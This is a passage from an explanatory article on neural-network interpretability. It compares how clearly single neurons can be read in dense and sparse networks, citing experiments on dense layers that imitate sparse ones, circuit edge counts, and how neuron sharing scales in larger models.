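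Evidence also suggests that tangling happens when a network has too few neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers, which had 8,192. Each dense neuron ended up combining roughly 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron responded to body parts, verbs after "they", the word "again" and expressions of time. But this layer was trained to copy existing specialized neurons. A small network that learns directly from text might learn broader concepts instead. Cammarata reports this pattern in image models, where a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car and a large network has separate neurons for specific kinds.

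If the late-2026 findings hold up, they weaken the claim that a network must be sparse before its neurons have clear meanings, which is one argument for constrained training. Using 100 times as much computation to get clear neurons would make little sense if those in ordinary networks were nearly as clear. There would also be less reason to use methods that build a separate sparse description of a model's activity.

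Dense models can be hard to interpret even when their neurons have clear meanings, because each neuron may receive input through thousands of weights. A description of when a neuron fires doesn't explain which of those weights made it fire. Dense circuits had about 16 times as many edges as sparse ones in the comparison by Gao and colleagues, and very few single weights in dense models had a reliable description. Larger models are harder still to interpret. inneratom-ai found that the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as Gemma 3 models get larger, but the number needed still rises.

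The neuron studies also concern MLP layers. Attention layers decide which earlier tokens matter, and in the string-closing circuit a reader could follow that decision only because a single query, key and value channel carried it. The new findings change little for small rule networks. These networks are appealing because they give an exact rule that anyone can check by hand, and a good description of each neuron in a dense classifier would not provide such a rule.
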